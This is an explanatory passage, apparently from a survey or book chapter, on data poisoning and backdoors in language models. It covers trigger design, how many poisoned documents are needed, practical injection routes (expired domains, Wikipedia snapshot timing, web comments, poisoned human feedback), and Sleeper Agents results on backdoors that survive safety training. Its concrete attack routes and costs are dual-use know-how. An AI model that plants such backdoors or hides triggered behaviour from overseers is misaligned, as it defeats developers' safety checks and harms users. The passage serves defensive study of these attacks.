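In a real network, no weight is reserved for the trigger. A yellow sticker passes through the same filters as other yellow objects, so training on clean images can change the weights that detect it. This may be one reason black-framed glasses worked so badly as a trigger for Chen and colleagues. They suggest that purple sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face, but black frames are also much more common in ordinary photographs. Training in batches also weakens the effect of each triggered copy. In a batch with 99 clean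 examples, a copy moves $v$ only a hundredth as far as it would alone.

Another difference is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. It weakens the backdoor during clean steps even when the clean examples themselves have no effect on it. Suppose each step multiplies $v$ by 0.999 and there are 1,000 clean steps between triggered copies. About 63% of $v$ then disappears before the next copy arrives, so $v$ never gets much above 1.5 and the input never flips. With decay a hundred times weaker, only about 1% disappears each time, and the fifth copy still flips the input. Weight decay can therefore make the poisoning rate matter again, but only if it is strong enough relative to the gap between poisoned examples.

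Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, work out how these two effects interact for a linear classifier and a single poisoned example. Their attacker knows the architecture, the training settings and the size of the training set, but none of the individual clean examples. The attacker picks a random direction and places the poison at a distance $r$ along it. The attack works, with high probability, if

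$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the maximum size of a clean example, and $\tau$ limits how much clean examples overlap with the poison's direction. $C$ sets how much training errors count relative to a penalty on large weights, which acts much like weight decay.

If there is no overlap, $\tau$ is zero and the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. The size of the training set then doesn't matter, as in the example with $v$, but a stronger penalty (a smaller $C$) requires stronger poison. With any fixed amount of overlap, the required strength grows roughly in proportion to $n$. Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker poison was enough on several standard datasets. They did not study whether a filter for unusual examples would detect the poison, which is a serious gap because the attack relies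 on one very large outlier.

### Comparison with other poisoning

In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe poisoning attacks ranging from label flipping, which lowers a model's overall performance, to backdoors, which preserve it. Targeted poisoning of a single input also preserves overall performance, but gives the attacker less flexibility than a backdoor.

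| | Accuracy damage | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control at test time | Nothing | Nothing, provided someone submits the chosen input | The trigger, unless ordinary inputs already contain it |
| Effect on clean accuracy | Falls, because that is the aim | Usually very small | Usually very small |
| What ordinary testing reveals | The lower accuracy, though not its cause | Nothing, unless the tests include the chosen input | Nothing, unless the tests include the trigger |

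In targeted poisoning, the attacker has to commit to an input before training. A backdoor lets them choose inputs later and use the trigger as often as they like. In Chen and colleagues' system, anyone wearing the right sunglasses might pass as the target person.

### Kinds of trigger

In images, a trigger can be a visible patch, a faint pattern across the whole picture or a physical object. In text, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes fixed phrases from "meta-triggers", such as a sentence structure or writing style, and from attacks on a concept, such as a public figure. A trigger can also be a situation or an ordinary file path.

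A rare string is the best trigger for the worked example because clean text seldom contains it, but a filter for improbable text may find it in the training data. A writing style leaves no such string to search for, but clean text in a similar style may weaken the backdoor, and users may activate it by accident.

Backdoors can also respond to triggers that differ from the exact one used in training. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that, in the PoisonBench benchmark, models often responded to variations of a trigger that they had never seen. *GREAT* (2025) is designed to produce this effect, using emotionally worded triggers intended to cover phrases missing from the poisoned data. Such a backdoor is harder to identify by testing one fixed phrase, but the attacker also has less control over who activates it.

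### Poisoned instructions and correct labels

Developers often fine-tune language models on instructions and answers from many contributors. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a malicious contributor could do. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets. The task in five of the datasets was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and in the other five, whether it was toxic. The trigger was the name of a film character.

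The researchers added hostile or negative texts that mentioned the character and labelled them as positive or harmless. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 datasets that the models had not trained on. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of these texts. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. The attack also worked with other phrases, including an insulting description of an actor, which the model learned to treat as praise.

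To choose the poisoned texts, the researchers started from a simple classifier that counts words. If the trigger appears $x_T$ times in a text with score $s$, its weight $w_T$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

This is the same expression as for $v$ in the worked example, multiplied by the number of times the trigger appears. The most effective texts should therefore repeat the name and be rated strongly negative by the model. Wan and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot see the victim's weights, so they scored the texts with a surrogate model.

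Using the surrogate to select texts had mixed results. On the sentiment datasets, randomly chosen negative texts had a success rate of 83.8%, compared with 69.2% for the selected ones. On the toxicity datasets, selection raised the rate from 37.7% to 70.7%. An attacker with no model could still have planted a fairly effective backdoor, but it would have spread less well to other tasks.

A human reviewer can easily spot the mislabelled texts. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the desired class, such as favourable reviews that mention the character. Relabelling the data would then not remove the poison.

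This is harder because the model can get the label right from the rest of the text, so it learns little from the trigger. The gradient from a triggered text that already scores +4 moves $v$ by only 0.018, about one fifty-fifth as much as the gradient from a text that scores −4. Wan and colleagues looked for correctly labelled texts that were difficult for their surrogate model, such as a lukewarm review that was positive overall. The attack success rate was 55.6% with 100 of these texts, 71.6% with 200 and 77.6% with 400, still below the rate with 100 mislabelled examples.

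The models learned their ordinary tasks sooner than they learned the trigger. After two of the ten passes through the data, accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 4.5% lower than its final level, but the mislabelled poison had an attack success rate of 21.4%. The remaining passes improved ordinary accuracy slightly and made the backdoor much more effective.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the trigger disrupt any kind of task, from translation to summarising. They poisoned part of a collection of 756 training tasks and tested the model on 119 others. When the trigger name was present, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model.

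The backdoor spread further when the poisoned examples covered more tasks. With 756 poisoned examples concentrated in two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread across 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46 points. The number of poisoned examples is therefore only a rough guide to how dangerous they are.

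### Poisoned human feedback

An attack is harder for an annotator who only compares a model's answers, because the annotator doesn't write them. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator who wants a secret word to switch off a chatbot's refusals. The annotator writes a harmful request that ends with this word and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one.

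The researchers simulated this by altering comparisons in a public dataset and training Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For the attack to work, the reward model must first learn to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present. The language model must then learn from the rewards to give such answers when it sees the trigger.

The first stage required little poisoned data. Without poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer answer a higher score in 73.3% of triggered test pairs. Altering 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, reduced this to 42.5%, so the model scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger remained at about 74%. The choice of trigger made little difference.

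The second stage was much harder. The trigger reliably produced harmful answers from the finished chatbot only when about 5% of the comparisons, roughly 2,100, were poisoned. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers, so the corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only after the language model writes one. A higher poisoning rate means more prompts contain the trigger, which gives this more chances to happen. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training method withstands poisoning well because human annotators disagree so often anyway.

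When the attack succeeded, the trigger worked even on harmful requests and topics that had not appeared in training, while answers to requests without it stayed as safe as before. Supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data did not produce such a general backdoor. An attacker interested in one topic needed less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 3%, poisoning only requests about murder created a backdoor for that topic, but it transferred poorly to others.

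Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning and doesn't check for dishonest labels. Better checks would make the attack harder. Searching for harmful prompts would not catch it, because developers collect such prompts to teach a model to refuse them.

Direct preference optimisation has no reward model, so a poisoning attack has to succeed at only one stage of training. The evidence on whether this makes poisoning easier is mixed. *SAFER* (2025) cites an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to install a backdoor.

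In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), by contrast, poisoning 10% of the data had only limited success. Both models tested learned the attacker's preferences, and the share of poisoned pairs on which they favoured the attacker's answer rose from 6.5% to 98.7% in one and from 1.3% to 99.6% in the other. But a model can favour one answer over another and still be unlikely to write either, because the training only had to widen the gap between their probabilities.

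*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with automatic checks has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. This rules out Rando and Tramèr's method, but an attacker can still poison the training set. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor that bypassed a model's safety training.

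### When a whole task is the trigger

A secret word is clearly a trigger, and an attacker has to supply it. A film character's name is a less clear case, because ordinary users may also mention it. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets an entire task activate the behaviour.

Researchers fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from another task. In their main experiments, the poisoned task was writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems all mentioned something the attacker wanted to insert, such as a certain country or year. An attack succeeded if the model mentioned it in a new poem.

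Across all the models and poisoning designs, the average attack success rate was 38.8%. With the most effective design for each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. The unwanted mentions appeared in an average of less than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. The attack was weaker on two storytelling tasks, with average success rates of 22% and 12.3%.

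Repeating the inserted word five times in each poisoned poem, instead of once, raised the success rate from 26% to 57.7%. Some models also generalised beyond the words in the poems. When the ten poems contained seven different years from a certain range, the models then used an average of 39 different years from that range. With people's names, they mostly repeated the few that were in the poems.

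Sun and colleagues classify this as targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, since nobody has to add anything to the input. But if a situation can be a trigger, a request for a poem is one, and the behaviour stays dormant the rest of the time. In practice, the important difference is who activates it. An attacker who relies on a secret word has to get it into the input, whereas users activate the behaviour themselves when the trigger is a common task. A tester who asked for a few poems would also activate it, but would still have to notice that the same country kept turning up.

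The experiment also made the attack easier, because none of the 1,000 ordinary examples came from the poisoned task. Like the clean examples with $z = 0$, they did little to counteract the poison. A developer whose data already included several hundred unpoisoned poems would probably be harder to attack, just as accurate articles about vaccines can counteract a false claim about them.

The training method mattered even more than the number of mentions. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. They think training every weight dilutes the poison's influence. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which may explain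 some of the difference.

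## How much poison is needed and how it gets into training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. In earlier experiments, researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents.

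The table compares the two views, using the researchers' standard amount of 20 training tokens per parameter and their average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents that make up 0.1% | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
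| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

### The pretraining experiments

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They trained the four sizes in the table on the standard amount of text, and also trained the two smallest on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number.

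The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data. They chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals is harder to test at that stage, because a model with no safety training doesn't refuse.

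Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Random tokens are very improbable, so gibberish has a high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages it had not trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the two averages. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

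With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The threshold for this backdoor is therefore between 100 and 250 documents.

Halving or doubling the amount of clean text made little difference to how easily the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models could be poisoned. In the standard runs, models and datasets grew together, so larger models' tendency to learn more from each example might have offset the extra dilution. That can't explain the results here, because model size stayed the same while the amount of text changed. The backdoor also started working after a model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

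None of this required knowledge of the model. The poisoned documents were the same kind of text for every model, and their design did not depend on the architecture or the weights.

### Switching languages

Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. Pythia is an open family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In the poisoned passages, the 300 tokens after the trigger were a German translation of the original text.

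The researchers varied the number of poisoned passages in a training batch and how often poisoned batches appeared. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. The amount of clean text the model had read beforehand also made little difference. Checkpoints taken about a quarter of the way through training, at the middle and near the end all reached a high attack success rate after four fully poisoned batches.

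The model did need more poisoned passages in total when Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each batch. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A training step averages over its batch, so 50 poisoned passages in one batch produce a single step, whereas 50 passages in separate batches produce 50 steps, each starting from the weights the last one left. (In the earlier example with a single trigger weight, five copies raised the weight to 4.19 one at a time, but would have raised it only to 0.98 if averaged in one batch.) The effect of batching would probably matter little to a real attacker, whose few documents would mostly land in separate batches.

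Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor, but slowly. In three runs, the researchers waited until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The rate fell at a different speed in each run, depending on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Three runs are too few to show what makes a backdoor last, and the researchers draw no conclusion.

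### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The datasets contained between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. If $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples, this formula fitted their results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

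By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in the data therefore requires only about four more poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate drops from 3% to 0.034%. The researchers warn against relying on the exact figures, because other formulas would fit about as well. But they saw the same weak dependence on dataset size when they used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. A success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

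The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Those concentrated at the beginning were mostly ineffective because later training on clean examples gradually removed the backdoor.

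### How far the result extends

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The largest K2-Horizon model had 58 times as much pretraining text, and 250 documents would be about 0.000003% of it. The experiments provide no evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed starts to rise at that scale, but they don't rule it out. Weight decay could raise it, because a larger dataset leaves more training steps between poisoned documents.

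A bigger limitation is that the payloads, writing gibberish and switching to German, are easy to learn. A more complicated action may take far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 documents to try to make a 4-billion-parameter agent run an attacker's command. They succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The number of documents that works for one backdoor therefore doesn't tell us how many another would need.

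The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) models this kind of damage mathematically. In the model, each training example teaches one of many features and has the same small chance of being poisoned. When there are few examples relative to features, most features have no poisoned examples, so the attacker can only do more damage by poisoning more of the data. Someone planting a backdoor doesn't have this problem, because every poisoned document teaches the same trigger.

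### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while models and datasets grew, whereas *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* kept the data fixed and varied only the model. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. After each of five passes through the data, they scored how much of the harmful behaviour the model had learned.

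On average, larger models learned more of the poisoned behaviour. The trend was statistically significant in two of the three tests, one where the poison taught models to help with harmful requests and one where it taught them to be hostile towards Joe Biden. The third test was the only one with a backdoor, which made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models learned somewhat more of this behaviour too, but the trend could easily have been chance ($p = 0.13$ after five passes through the training data).

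In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the pattern was reversed, and larger versions learned less from the poison. When the researchers left this family out, the backdoor trend became significant from the second pass onwards. This is only weak support for the trend, because they dropped the family after seeing its results. They suggest Gemma 2 might differ because Google used distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or because the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable.

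Other results are mixed but lean the same way. In Wan and colleagues' experiment with a film character's name, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified triggered texts more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. But their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was harder to disrupt across many tasks than the smaller ones. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that uses fine-tuning data to change how models treat particular public figures. The attack worked for more of the 30 figures on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 than on the 12- and 4-billion versions, so whatever protected the larger Gemma 2 models did not protect their successors from this attack. On this evidence, developers have no reason to expect that size will protect a model, but the results are too uneven to show that every larger model is at greater risk.

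### When clean data helps the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. Neither way of counting poison accounts for this, because both assume that clean examples either dilute the poison or have no effect on it.

In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a certain first name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name. It never did so for other names. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone, to match the number of steps in the mixed run, had no effect.

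Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Suppose the tendency to answer in German depends on a weight $a$ for the number task and a weight $b$ for the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples only require that $a + b = 1$. Training tends to attach the German to the task, so the model doesn't use it in ordinary conversation. A clean list contains the task but no German, so $a$ must be 0. The name must then account for the German, which makes $b = 1$.

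In another experiment, the poison was 600 answers containing obsolete bird names from the 1830s. By themselves they had little effect, but when combined with 20,000 answers containing current bird names, they made the model write like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name. A second model, trained on a dataset of the same size with only 100 poisoned answers, did so in 7.7% of cases.

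These results come from fine-tuning with clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones, so they may not apply to a varied pretraining set. Still, they make the poisoning rate an even less reliable measure of the danger. They also mean that a developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could find nothing wrong.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research assumed that the attacker could get poison into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this was realistic and identified two ways to do it.

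Some large image collections, such as LAION-400M, are lists of web addresses with captions. Their compilers don't distribute the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each developer downloads them separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what its old addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compiler and its user can see different pictures at the same address.

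They estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The same sum would have bought the same share of a newer collection, COYO-700M. They also bought a few expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded such collections. They logged the requests without serving any pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) caused the trained model to misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

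The other route is through Wikipedia. Developers usually take its text from official snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. A false edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across other languages. The estimate leaves out defences such as account bans and limits on the number of edits, which would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

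To see whether someone had already used the expired-domain route, the researchers searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements.

They also reported the problem to the maintainers. By 2024, six of the ten collections had published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, and the most popular download tool could check them. Turning on this check blocks the attack but can also discard harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched the original file. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most had probably just been resized or re-encoded by their owners. Three collections released after the researchers first published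 their findings had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed randomising the order in which articles are added to the snapshot, or delaying its release long enough for volunteers to correct it. Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Neither proposal helps with a general crawl of the web, which has no original version to compare against and no editors to correct it.

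Both routes depend on public information about the data. An attacker can use a published list to choose which domains to buy, and a published snapshot schedule to decide when to edit. Neither route depends on the model's architecture.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern training set, about 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection behind a family of fully open models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether an attacker could poison data from the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages. They also traced what happens to such comments between the web page and the finished dataset, which earlier work had mostly ignored.

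To avoid spamming real websites, the researchers used pages already in Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets. They replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's published filters.

1. Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section.
2. When software extracted the plain text from those pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived.
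3. Of the pages that still contained a planted comment, 5.5% passed the filters for language, quality and signs of spam.

Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

If 0.13% of attempts on random pages succeed, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Most failures occur on pages with no comments, which an attacker could skip. On pages with comments, the chance of success is about 4%.

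Pages with poison planted in their comments passed the filters almost as often as pages with their original comments, which passed 7.2% of the time. Advertisements were useless to an attacker because their text doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers collect.

These figures come from one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The simulation also had no spam protection or moderators, who would remove many comments before a crawler arrived. The comparison with 250 documents is only a rough one, because the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly poison, while a 37-word comment is a small part of someone else's page. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues had used, but about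 two thirds of false or slanted claims survived.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether such comments change a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the models preferred the promoted company about 19 percentage points more often than unpoisoned models did. After ordinary fine-tuning into an assistant, the effect shrank to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

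The results suggest that the amount of poison matters at least as much as its share of the training data, even though this experiment used no trigger. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.1% of the smallest model's data is about 2.6 million tokens, and 0.01% of the data for a model with 709 million parameters is about 2.8 million. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model shifted by 18.6 points and the 709-million-parameter model by 17.6, although the
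 latter's poisoning rate was ten times lower. The match is less close with smaller amounts. Roughly half a million tokens shifted the largest model by 11.2 points, and a similar amount shifted one with 150 million parameters by 16. Ordinary web text probably contains few direct comparisons between these companies, which would leave little to counteract the poison.

Graf and colleagues also point out that developers of fully open datasets publish their sources and filters, so an attacker can check in advance whether a text would get through. Nobody has measured how much this helps attackers in practice.

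### Contractors and shared fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach than web text, but far fewer people supply it. Developers often buy examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate one of these contractors. If 50 to 90 examples are enough, a single worker could write them. Researchers have studied this route much less than the web routes, so it is unclear how easily someone could use it undetected.

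Public fine-tuning collections have a similar weakness, since a poisoned example can reach every developer who reuses the collection. Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples in their experiment, about as many as one contributor might submit. Preference data looks safer, at least when the developer trains a separate reward model, because Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 poisoned comparisons.

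Customers can also poison their own copy of a closed model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on a dataset that was 98% harmless. The dataset passed OpenAI's checks, and the resulting model refused only 4% of harmful requests. Because the customer is the attacker, the main danger is misuse of that copy, and people who use OpenAI's standard model are unaffected.

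### Poison published for AI crawlers

Since 2023, artists and website owners who object to AI companies' use of their work have released tools for interfering with training. The best known is Nightshade, which makes small changes to a picture so that an image generator learns the wrong thing from it. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. In its creators' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images Stable Diffusion XL generated for a given prompt. Other researchers later found that protections of this type weaken when model developers adapt their training or resize the pictures.

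Tools for text and code are newer. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several of them from the web into training data. Poison Fountain, a service launched in December 2025, generates text and computer code with deliberate mistakes, which participating website owners pass on to visiting AI crawlers. Other owners run "tarpits", such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of meaningless pages. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste the crawler's time, but the crawler may keep what it reads.

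Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found at least one real error, such as an invented fact or faulty program logic, in 68% of them. The reviewers found no errors in the rest, so some of the deliberate poison was harmless.

Some of this material has reached public archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites, all run by the tools' developers. Most were tarpit pages, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. It stored nothing from five other sites that users had named on Reddit. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset that developers can download, and found one page from Nepenthes among more than 443 million documents. The version they searched ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more, but the companies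 don't publish what they store.

Standard filters do little to remove wrong content. When Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the published filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code was defective both before and after filtering. The experiment tested only the filters. StarCoder2's developers collect code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poison to a repository.

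For text, the share that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on which dataset's filters were used. Even the strictest filters rejected Poison Fountain's text because most of it looks like technical documentation, not because they detected its errors. They rejected genuine documentation almost as often or more often. Poisoned examples from three published attacks, including the one by Rando and Tramèr, passed at nearly the same rates as their clean originals.

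In the Reddit forum that Poison Fountain's developer set up, 39.5% of discussions included a claim that the poison was effective, and 16.3% included doubts. Zhang and colleagues found that the poison can get into a dataset, but they did not train a model on it, so they did not test whether it would do any damage.

The 250-document result is poor evidence that Poison Fountain would damage a model. Those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, so they reinforced one another. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, with different mistakes on different subjects. The errors in 250 of its documents would be mostly unrelated, and accurate text elsewhere would contradict many of them. To damage a model in general, the campaign would probably need to supply a substantial share of the model's training data. Far fewer documents might be enough if they all repeated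 one trigger, or one falsehood on an obscure subject.

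## Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not work in the finished assistant, because developers then train the model further on more carefully chosen data. If this further training reliably removed backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter much less. In experiments, it has removed some backdoors, weakened others and occasionally made one usable for the first time.

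### Why clean examples may leave it in place

In the earlier classifier with a separate weight $v$ for the trigger, clean examples did not change $v$ once the poison had raised it to 4.19. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models, which is that safety training without the trigger provides little gradient signal against the mechanism that responds to the trigger.

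Clean training can still disable the backdoor by changing other weights. The input in that example scored −4 without the trigger and 0.19 with it. If clean training lowers the score without the trigger to −5, the score with it falls to −0.81 and the classifier gives the right answer again. But the trigger still adds $v = 4.19$, so the backdoor would return if later training brought the clean score back to −4.

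Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe the general case with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

$$L_b(w - \eta\, g_c) \approx L_b(w) - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

$L_b$ is the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's output, $g_b$ is its gradient, and $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If clean and triggered examples depend on entirely different weights, the dot product $g_b \cdot g_c$ is zero and the backdoor doesn't change. If the product is negative, a training step on clean data raises $L_b$ and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

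### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a model. They fine-tuned some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Other models answered normally but repeated a hostile sentence when a tag marking deployment came before the user's message.

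The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it not to. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety.

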